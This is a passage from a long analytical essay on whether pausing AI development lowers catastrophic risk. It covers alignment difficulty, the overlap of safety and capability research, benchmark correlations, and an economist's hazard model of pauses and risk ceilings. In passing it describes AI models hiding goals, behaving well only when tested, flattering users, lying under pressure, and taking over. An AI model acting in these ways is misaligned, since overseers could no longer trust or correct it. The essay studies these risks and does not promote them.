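Safety researchers would have plenty of useful work to do with more time. Amodei, who thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Hubinger's proposed projects include deliberately building models with long-term goals of their own to see which methods find and remove those goals, improving interpretability tools, and learning to predict when good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations. Hubinger expects interpretability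 tools to hold up better than watching a model's behaviour, because a smarter model can more easily act well in a test than avoid thinking about the test.

The effort people make may matter as much as the time they have. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments have the will to coordinate internationally and safety research gets a lot more investment. A delay in which developers kept their staff and chips on other work would not meet those conditions.

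### How hard is alignment?

How much a delay helps depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's 2023 essay described three possibilities: existing methods might already be largely sufficient, alignment might be achievable but take a great deal of work, or it might be impossible to control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the second case.

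Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later drew a finer scale of how hard alignment might be, which Hubinger uses in his essay. The scale runs from trivial to impossible. The points in between, from easier to harder, are developing the steam engine, the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon, and solving P versus NP. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and computer scientists have worked on it since 1971 without settling it.

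Suppose that superintelligence is two years away and each level of difficulty corresponds to a certain number of years of further work. The numbers below are invented.

| Difficulty of alignment | Work still needed | Solved in time with no delay? | With a two-year delay? | With a ten-year delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steam engine | 3 years | No | Yes | Yes |
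| Apollo | 10 years | No | No | Yes |
| P versus NP | 50 years | No | No | No |
| Impossible | No amount is enough | No | No | No |

The two-year delay changes the outcome only if alignment needs between two and four more years of work, while the ten-year delay changes it if alignment needs between two and twelve. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment needs two to four years should therefore lower their estimate of the risk by up to 40 percentage points if there is a two-year delay. Someone who gives that range a 5% chance should lower theirs by at most 5 points, so two people can agree on all four premises and still disagree about whether a short delay is worthwhile.

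In the last two rows, delay mainly postpones the outcome. It could prevent the outcome if people used the time to discover how hard the problem is and then decided not to build superintelligence. Anthropic warned in 2023 that discovering this might be difficult, since the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. If it is no harder than building the steam engine, he expects developers to succeed. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees, using the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam engines pumped water and didn't need brakes. Cugnot reportedly built his vehicle without them, and is said to have driven it into a wall. Later engineers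 could add brakes, but a developer who makes an equally simple mistake with superintelligence may not get a second attempt. So even an easy problem can be dangerous if people rush it, and even a short delay would then be valuable.

### A year or two, or many years?

The researchers who expect ordinary engineering to be enough tend to be hopeful but still worried. Leike is more optimistic about alignment than ever, but worries that automated AI research may leave little time to finish the work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, observes that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but adds that their alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes.

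Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. In November he wrote that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He still opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

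The AI Futures Project replied the day after the November essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a risk can be greatly reduced without becoming very small, as in a fall from 40% to 15%. The two sides still disagree about how soon the risk could become very small, and neither has a measurement that would settle the question.

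Lifland's colleagues have given rough estimates of the time needed. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that the move to superintelligence should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and that if only humans did the research, even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. In the group's own proposal, Plan A, superintelligence arrives around 2040, and the pause can continue longer if alignment is still unsolved. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

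Yudkowsky and Soares would wait longer still. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others have drafted an international agreement that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risk, with no fixed date for restarting. The lack of a date follows from Soares's view of the research, because nobody can know the date in advance if the essential work consists of long sequences of ideas. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander objects that an agreement would probably collapse if it lasted fifty years without results, so he prefers a plan that uses the time within a decade or two.

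A commenter on Soares's post expects much less from any delay. The commenter considers the time between people understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guesses that each doubling of it is worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On this view, going from one year to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen, and going from two years to sixteen, which is three doublings, would be worth only 1.5–3%.

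Much of the disagreement is about how much AI can speed up sequential research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, and finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years if they were themselves honest and aligned. For sequential research, their speed matters more than their number. At a hundred times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year pieces of research would take three months.

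But that assumes AI can do all of the work. If people have to do a tenth of it at their own speed, for example by checking the results, the piece takes about 2.7 years. If they have to do half, it takes more than twelve. Experiments that need a long training run would add to this, since speeding up a model's reasoning doesn't speed up the chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* shows that similar limits could slow down automated capability research too. If they did, takeoff would be slower and safety researchers would get some extra time without anyone arranging it.

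How much checking people need to do depends on how far they can trust the AI systems doing the research. Hubinger points out that developers would have to align these systems first, which might mean solving some of the hard problems without the systems' help. A commenter under Leike's post adds that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A billion copies of the same model could all make the same subtle mistake, and people would have to find it at human speed.

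## Can safety research be separated from capability research?

Safety research and capability research overlap, though people who say that safety is in a race with AI progress treat them as separate. Methods that make a model safer often make it a better product, safety researchers need capable models to study, and many safety tests partly measure ability. Leike's plan would also involve overlap, since a model that is good at alignment research would probably be good at other AI research too. If the overlap were complete, slowing capability research would slow safety research just as much, and nobody could reduce the risk by favouring one over the other.

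### Training from human feedback

The best-known case of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s and worked on at OpenAI from 2017. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings and the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Christiano wanted to get this simple method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as how people can judge work they don't fully understand.

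Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes how human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media, after earlier chatbots had often been offensive. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its 2022 launch, and its success helped start the rush of investment into AI.

Christiano defended the work in 2023. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems until somebody has tried the simple solution, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same parts. He also thought the work had sped up AI very little, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it affected their profits. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI, on human feedback and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.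 He argued that holding the method back would have created an overhang, meaning unused ideas or computing power that allow a sudden jump later.

One commenter under Christiano's essay thought that ChatGPT alone had advanced capability research as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded largely because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy to use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. The commenter later pointed to the early Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without human feedback and which behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

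By the end of the exchange, Christiano guessed that OpenAI could have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses are for the whole release, so human feedback alone accounts for less. Even sixteen weeks is less than a third of the extra year that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, but four safety methods that each brought powerful AI forward by sixteen weeks would together bring it forward by more than a year.

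### Safety researchers need capable models

Christiano also wanted to test debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He later said models had to be about a hundred times larger than he had expected before such methods produced interesting results. Safety researchers could have thought of debate in 2017, but the models available then were too small for them to learn much about whether it worked.

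Some people at AI companies conclude that they help safety by building more capable models sooner. Soares disagrees because he expects developers to have little time left once models are close to being dangerous. Other groups will make the same discoveries or steal them, he argues, and excited people will talk themselves into going ahead.

Safety researchers' need for capable models is a good reason to study the strongest existing ones, but a weaker reason to rush to build stronger ones. If current models are as rich a source of insight as Amodei thinks, safety researchers still have a lot to learn from them. The case for building a stronger model is better when an experiment fails on every available model, as with debate.

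Understanding how a model works can also advance both safety and capabilities. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* lists as its first obstacle that the two are "likely intertwined". The essay compares language models to old software that seems to run smoothly until someone reads the code and finds decades of hacks and coincidences. A researcher who understood a model's hacks well enough to remove the dangerous ones could probably also make the model more capable by replacing the slow ones.

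### Do safety scores just measure ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ranking 26 chat models by safety puts them in the same order as ranking them by ability, as it would if safety were nothing more than ability. Each model's capability score was a weighted combination of its scores on 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The weights came from a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores.

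Ren and colleagues then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety test (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
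|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
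| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely tied to how capable the model was. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The improvement may be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But capability research would have produced it anyway, so it doesn't help safety research catch up.

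The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration and found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the extra term gives the first a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second a score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is about five times better.

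The negative correlations at the bottom of the table are more worrying than the positive ones at the top. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could never have helped to design a weapon. A more capable model therefore needs better safeguards just to be as safe as the one before it.

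Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, which are far weaker than today's. Later studies mostly agree that models' knowledge improves with ability, but find that their behavior often doesn't. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated accuracy from honesty by checking whether models under pressure say things they don't believe. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models with access to tools do something harmful, the correlation between safety and general ability was only about 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in that comparison and among the most likely to cause harm.

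The relationship between capability and safety can also reverse as models grow. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger models in two Chinese model families were generally safer, but that past a certain level of ability, models could become so inclined to help that they treated harmful requests as legitimate. Newer models also show little gain in safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

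Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a reason to distrust any single correlation. One test they examined, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Models' R-Judge results had a 71% correlation with their scores on a standard knowledge test when both kinds of record were weighted equally, but only 16% when the researchers counted just the safe records that a model correctly cleared. The second figure was 85% when they had tested only nine models. On R-Judge's own main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

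Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on which company had made them. They don't claim to know why, and they tested only a few models from each company. But the pattern fits the view that developers' choices affect how a model behaves, beyond what its ability would predict. If so, some safety problems need research of their own, and safety and capabilities can advance at different rates.

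### Can alignment research make things worse?

Nielsen argues that alignment research can increase the danger even when it succeeds. He thinks the basic problem with superintelligence is the power it provides, whether people or machines use it. It could help someone find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus.

An aligned model might refuse to help, but people can undo alignment. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that for a few hundred dollars they could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Militaries and some open-source developers will want models without the usual restrictions. Alignment also makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments, which attracts money and speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

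Nielsen adds that companies will pay for alignment because they need it to sell their products, so the world won't run short of it. He would rather see people work on laws, institutions and defences. He suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he calls this "a very strong statement" and hopes he is wrong.

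Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that alignment is what matters if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of making such a system safe, and that the market already supplies that part. A commenter replied that better institutions and defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting protection. Christiano had made a broader objection in 2023, when he compared leaving AI unhelpful in order to slow its progress with opposing improvements to the tax system in order to make the public resent taxes more.

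Nielsen's claim that companies would do the alignment work anyway is also in tension with his charge that alignment researchers have made extinction more likely. If companies would do the work anyway, a researcher speeds AI up very little by joining the field and slows it down very little by leaving. That supports his advice to work on something else much better than it supports the charge.

The claim that the market supplies enough alignment also holds better for some problems than for others. Companies fix a chatbot that insults customers because customers notice. But customers wouldn't notice a model that behaves well for now while hiding a goal, the kind of failure that worries Hubinger and Kokotajlo. Research on hidden goals is therefore less likely to happen without people who care about safety for its own sake, and it does less to make the product attractive.

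### How could a regulator tell the difference?

The overlap becomes a practical problem if a government requires AI companies to do safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such a rule, which would reserve a minimum share of each company's computing power for safety. Companies would then have an incentive to label their capability research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to object, because a company knows far more about its work than they do and most projects probably mix the two kinds of research.

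The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators avoid the question by requiring companies to publish all the code and results produced with the computing power reserved for safety research. If a company used that computing power to find a way of training models at half the cost, it would have to share the method with its rivals, who would benefit just as much without paying for the research. The company would do better to use its other computers for such work, so that it could keep the discovery secret and get ahead of its rivals.

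Publication would make some safety research less useful. A company would not want to reveal the design of its best models, so it might run its safety experiments on older or simpler systems, from which researchers would learn less about the best ones. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes letting companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and letting safety researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and ensure that any capability gains were published. The government would begin with a share so small that it would do no harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research, then raise it once the arrangement was producing mostly safety results.

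Publishing a capability gain removes the company's advantage but also gives the gain to every other developer. A publication rule would therefore discourage such discoveries without making them harmless. The AI Futures Project suggests instead that auditors check whether the work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. That would protect secrets better, but auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the publication rule was meant to avoid.

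Even honest safety research would advance capabilities somewhat. The AI Futures Project proposes reserving a quarter of computing power for safety research. In modelling this proposal, it assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending a fifth of that reserved computing power on capability research. Nobody has measured the real figure.

### Protection gained per step of capability

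Many projects advance both safety and capabilities, so it is more useful to ask how much protection a project adds for each step of capability than to classify it as one or the other. In the baseline timeline from the first section, researchers solve 0.8 safety problems for each of the ten steps to superintelligence, so they have solved eight of the ten problems when it arrives. A project that solves one more problem but also moves capabilities forward by half a step raises the total to 8.6, because researchers still solve 7.6 problems during the other nine and a half steps. A project that solves half a problem but moves capabilities forward by a whole step lowers the total to 7.7.

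To help, a project has to do better than the 0.8 that the rest of the field already achieves. The exercise with the planted flaw probably meets that standard easily, because it didn't make the model more capable. Training a larger model that happens to score better on TruthfulQA probably falls short. Human feedback is harder to judge, because Christiano and the commenter disagreed about both how many weeks were lost because of it and how much later safety research depended on it.

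Soares warns that research can do net harm even if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He occasionally hears people defend their research on this basis, and he thinks most of that research does more harm than good. In his hypothetical alignment project, a discovery completes all the work that people can share and brings superintelligence forward by only two years, but it still causes the project to finish too late. If he is right about alignment, a project should get little credit for safety work that many people could do quickly later, and a lot for shortening the work that can't be rushed.

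## How can the effect of delay on risk be calculated?

The number of safety problems researchers solve per step of capability shows whether safety research is catching up with capabilities. It doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and it leaves out the danger of running partly trusted systems during a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both in one model. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked whether a government could promise a limit on the danger and a completion date for development when nobody knows how well safety research works.

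### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

The model follows a leading AI lab through the takeoff. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Safety knowledge, S, starts at 0 and grows as researchers work. Gan measures S by how much protection it gives, so that a level of S multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−S), where e is about 2.718. For example, 0.69 units halve the hazard rate, and 4.05 units divide it by 57.

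The hazard rate at any moment is:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is state risk, the monthly hazard of running a model of capability F before any safety research. The second term contains k(F), the step risk of each unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, in units of capability per month, gives a monthly hazard that can be added to h(F).

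Suppose, using invented numbers, that halfway through the takeoff, state risk is 4% a month and crossing the next tenth of the capability scale carries a step risk of 6%. A lab that crosses this tenth in two months faces 8 percentage points of state risk and 6 of step risk, or 14 in total. A lab that takes four months faces 16 points of state risk and the same 6 of step risk, or 22 in total. The slower lab faces less risk over this stretch only if its extra research cuts its total by more than about a third, though the same research would also reduce its risk later.

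Adding up the hazard rate over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, which can be greater than 1. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If a lab operates at a hazard rate of 5% a month for 20 months, H is 1 and the probability is 63%. Halving H from 1.386 to 0.693 lowers the probability from 75% to 50%.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The government could instead cap the risk that each company may run, relying on outside assessors with the same access as employees. The group supposes this would cut the chance of takeover to about 40% and keep the United States ahead of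 China. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

These figures are judgments, and there are no data on past takeoffs to check them against. The group's figures also vary. According to a consultant's summary, *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), one member put the risk under domestic regulation at 55%, with only about half a year gained.

Gan then assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, at full speed, the lab spends half of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Gan also assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally to the hazard, which starts low and climbs steeply. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the lab covers the upper half of the capability scale. A month at the final hazard rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

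The remaining input is safety productivity, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it by treating the risk cap as if it were a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual pace but computing power stops growing, so the takeoff afterwards unfolds just as it would have, a year late. Gan solves for the productivity that brings the risk down to 40%, and finds that each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

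That figure may be too high, because a risk cap would do more than add time for research. The AI Futures Project expects it to push companies towards withdrawing models they catch misbehaving, and towards safer designs even when those cost more. If such measures account for part of the fall from 75% to 40%, a month of research is worth less than 8.3%.

### What a year's pause does

With these inputs, each month of research during the pause reduces the later hazard to 91.75% of its previous level, so twelve months reduce it to a fraction of 0.356. This lowers the cumulative hazard of a full-speed takeoff from 1.386 to 0.493. But the lab also runs its first model during that year, at a hazard rate that starts at 0.235% a month and falls as knowledge grows, which adds 0.018. The total hazard is 0.511, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%.

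Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would produce the 40%, so the result isn't evidence that a pause would work. The formula is more useful for calculating what the same pause would achieve if safety research were more or less productive.

| Safety productivity, relative to Gan's figure | Later hazard removed by a month of research | Hazard left after the pause | Hazard added by waiting | Risk of catastrophe |
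|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 15.8% | 0.175 | 0.012 | 17% |
| Gan's figure | 8.3% | 0.493 | 0.018 | 40% |
| Half | 4.2% | 0.827 | 0.022 | 57% |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 1.071 | 0.025 | 67% |
| Zero | 0% | 1.386 | 0.028 | 76% |

Only the second row comes from Gan's paper. The other rows are new calculations that use the same formula and keep the full-speed risk at 75%.

A year's pause could therefore lower the risk by 58 percentage points or raise it by almost one, depending on how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard, which nobody knows. The pause would be harmful only if the research were very unproductive. Pausing at the start of the takeoff adds a hazard of 0.235% a month, while the research reduces a cumulative hazard of 1.386 still to come. The pause breaks even if a month of research removes about 0.17% of that later hazard, a fiftieth of Gan's figure. The direction of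 the effect is much more certain than its size, provided that the first systems of the takeoff really are as safe to run as this assumes.

Many people would start from a lower risk than 75%. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. He also cites surveys of AI researchers that found median estimates of 5–10%. If the pause cut the cumulative hazard in the same proportion as before, a 25% risk would fall to about 10%, and a 5% risk to about 2%. The pause would remove a larger share of the risk than in Gan's example, but far fewer percentage points.

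### Can a government promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline?

Gan imagines a government that promises never to let the hazard rate pass a ceiling of 4.92% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The government also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year behind its full-speed date, because a rival could otherwise overtake. An 18-month takeoff would then have to finish within 30 months.

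The most capable model is the hardest to keep under the ceiling. With no safety knowledge, the state risk of running it would be 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. That risk is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

How long that takes depends on how much the lab can speed up its safety research. Gan assumes that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power available. If the lab moved all of its computing power to safety, researchers would have twenty times as much as usual but would learn only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20). At that speed, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17.2 months.

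That fits within 30 months, but only if the productivity of safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 57%, of Gan's figure. This means that a month of ordinary safety research must remove at least 4.8% of later hazard. At half of Gan's productivity, the work would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Changing the timing of the pause or the order of the work wouldn't lower the minimum productivity, because the knowledge has to exist before anyone runs the final model.

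The time required is more sensitive to research productivity than to how far the hazard must fall. All-out research would take about 10 months to cut the hazard 10-fold, 17 months to cut it 57-fold, and 27 months to cut it 570-fold. Halving productivity would double the time. A government could still meet its deadline if it underestimated the danger of the final model by a factor of ten, but not if it overestimated productivity by a factor of two.

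### Learning first

Gan's plan for keeping both promises is to "learn, then replay". For 12 months, the lab puts all of its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then follows the same capability schedule it would have followed without the pause, but a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety.

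The plan works if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times Gan's fitted figure. At 0.69, the first year produces 1.96 units of safety knowledge and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74. Cutting the hazard 57-fold takes only 4.05 units, but the plan needs the rest to offset step risk, which doubles the final hazard for a lab moving at full speed. The risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8% at this productivity and 2% at the fitted figure. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted figure, Gan's results don't show whether any plan could keep both promises.

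The low risk under learn-then-replay comes more from the safety research than from the ceiling on the hazard rate. A lab whose hazard rate stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a cumulative hazard of 1.476 and a 77% chance of catastrophe, which is worse than going at full speed. Under learn-then-replay, the hazard rate is far below the ceiling for most of the takeoff and reaches it only at the end.

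The drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months, and a company with no sales for that long would need outside funding. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the fitted figure, a milder plan would also be enough to keep both promises. The lab would learn for seven and a half months, then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. That would leave an 8% risk at the fitted productivity, four times the risk under the stricter plan.

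### The same year, used differently

Gan simulated several other rules. For each rule in the table below, the longest delay to any stage of development is about a year. All the simulations in the table use the fitted productivity of safety research.

| What the lab does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 75.0% |
| Uses only models at least 21 months old for its research | 68.2% |
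| Slows down whenever it would pass the risk ceiling | 64.5% |
| Stops capability research for a year and serves customers instead | 62.7% |
| Stops capability research for a year and moves its computing power to safety | 20.2% |
| Limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and gives safety 25% | 16.4% |
| Learns, then replays with all spare computing power in safety | 2.0% |

The plans that leave the least risk all put far more computing power into safety research than the usual 5%. When the lab spends the year serving customers, safety knowledge grows at only half its usual speed. Computing power also keeps growing during the pause, so the lab catches up afterwards. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only about five months. (The 40% case isn't in the table because Gan assumed there that computing power stood still.)

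A lab could also reduce the risk without any delay. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the lab takes all the extra computing power for safety from what would have served customers, so every advance in capability arrives on its original date. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the lab spends more of the extra computing power early on, a full-speed risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. The hypothetical timelines illustrated the same point about relative speed, but without probabilities.

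### Why slowing down without learning can raise the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower lab takes the same steps but spends longer in danger between them. At full speed, state risk and step risk each contribute 0.693 to Gan's cumulative hazard. A lab that took twice as long between steps would double the contribution from state risk to 1.386 and leave the contribution from step risk unchanged. Its cumulative hazard would be 2.079, and its risk of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

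The rules that Gan simulated add less risk than that, because they don't slow every part of the takeoff equally. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30, but raises the risk by only 5.4 points if safety research does nothing. Most of the extra time comes early, when the models are safest to run. The first steps take about two and a half times as long as at full speed, while the last ones take only about a quarter longer because computing power has grown. Making the lab use old models for its research slows it mostly near the end, when state risk is highest, and raises the risk by 16.8 points.

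A ceiling on the hazard rate can also increase the total risk. When safety research is weak, the lab has to wait a long time before each advance is safe enough to allow. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the ceiling delays development by 52 months instead of 12 and raises the risk from 75% to 95%. Many of those months are safer than they would have been at full speed, but there are so many more of them that the total risk rises. With a ceiling, a government knows how dangerous each stage will be but not when it will arrive, and the reverse is true if it instead fixes how the lab divides its computing power.

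These comparisons depend on what stays fixed when productivity changes. Gan's 95% is based on a full-speed risk of 75% however well safety research works, which implies that the systems are less dangerous when the research is weaker. Under that assumption, the ceiling at half productivity raises the risk from 75% to 81.6%. If the danger of the systems is held fixed instead, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. The deadline is missed under both assumptions, because the ceiling delays development by more than two years in each case.

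In one exception, a pause lowers the risk even though nobody learns anything. If computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start, the lab waits while its models are fairly safe, then moves through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage removes 0.201, so the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points.

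This result offers little reassurance because it relies on Gan's assumption that a step in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the lab takes it. People who worry about an overhang expect a sudden jump to be more dangerous. If they are right, the 4.7-point benefit could shrink or become a loss.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that every month of research removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard, so researchers never completely solve alignment. A short delay always helps a little, and a long one helps a lot. If alignment is more like the Apollo programme, researchers might work for nine years with little effect on the danger and then remove most of it in the tenth. A one-year pause might then remove almost none of the danger or nearly all of it, depending on how close researchers already were. Gan's assumption that a lab can learn 2.74 times as fast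 by adding computing power would also fail if alignment requires the 25-year pieces of research that Soares describes.

Gan's main case also assumes that safety knowledge from early models fully protects later ones, which Hubinger doubts. Gan tested a version in which half of that knowledge stops being useful by the end of the takeoff. The productivity needed for learn-then-replay then rises from 0.69 to 1.07 times the fitted figure, so the plan would fail even at the productivity assumed in Gan's main example.

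Doubling the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months matters less. It lowers the minimum productivity for keeping both promises from 0.57 to 0.50, and the minimum for learn-then-replay from 0.69 to 0.59.

In the main case, the hazard stops once AI can beat top experts at nearly everything. Gan justifies this by arguing that such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. Superintelligence comes after that point, so a 2% risk during the takeoff leaves out the danger from superintelligence. Anyone who expects the later systems to be hard to control has to add that danger separately.

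The model also assumes that the lab obeys its rules and that its computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. A real company that could use only a small share of its computing power for capability research could buy more chips to compensate. The assumed division of computing power may also be wrong. In the companion paper, Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% in the model.

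Enforcing the ceiling would be difficult even if the lab complied, because nobody can measure a hazard rate directly. The AI Futures Project admits that risk assessment is subjective and that companies would press assessors for lower figures. It also notes that METR's risk reports contain no numerical estimates of risk. To measure safety productivity, assessors would need to know the hazard before and after a piece of research precisely enough to tell an 8% fall from a 4% fall. In Gan's example, a government that can't tell those two apart doesn't know whether a year's pause would leave a 40% risk or a 57% risk, or whether its ceiling and deadline are compatible.

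## Is extra time worth more early or late?

Gan's main calculation puts the pause at the start of the takeoff and gives every month of safety research the same value, though the value probably varies a great deal. In a late pause, researchers would have stronger models to study and AI systems that could do some of the work. Research done in an early pause could make every later model safer, and the models in use during the pause would be less dangerous. Someone who can delay for only one year has to weigh the better research of a late pause against the longer protection of an early one.

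### A pause in 2023 and a pause now

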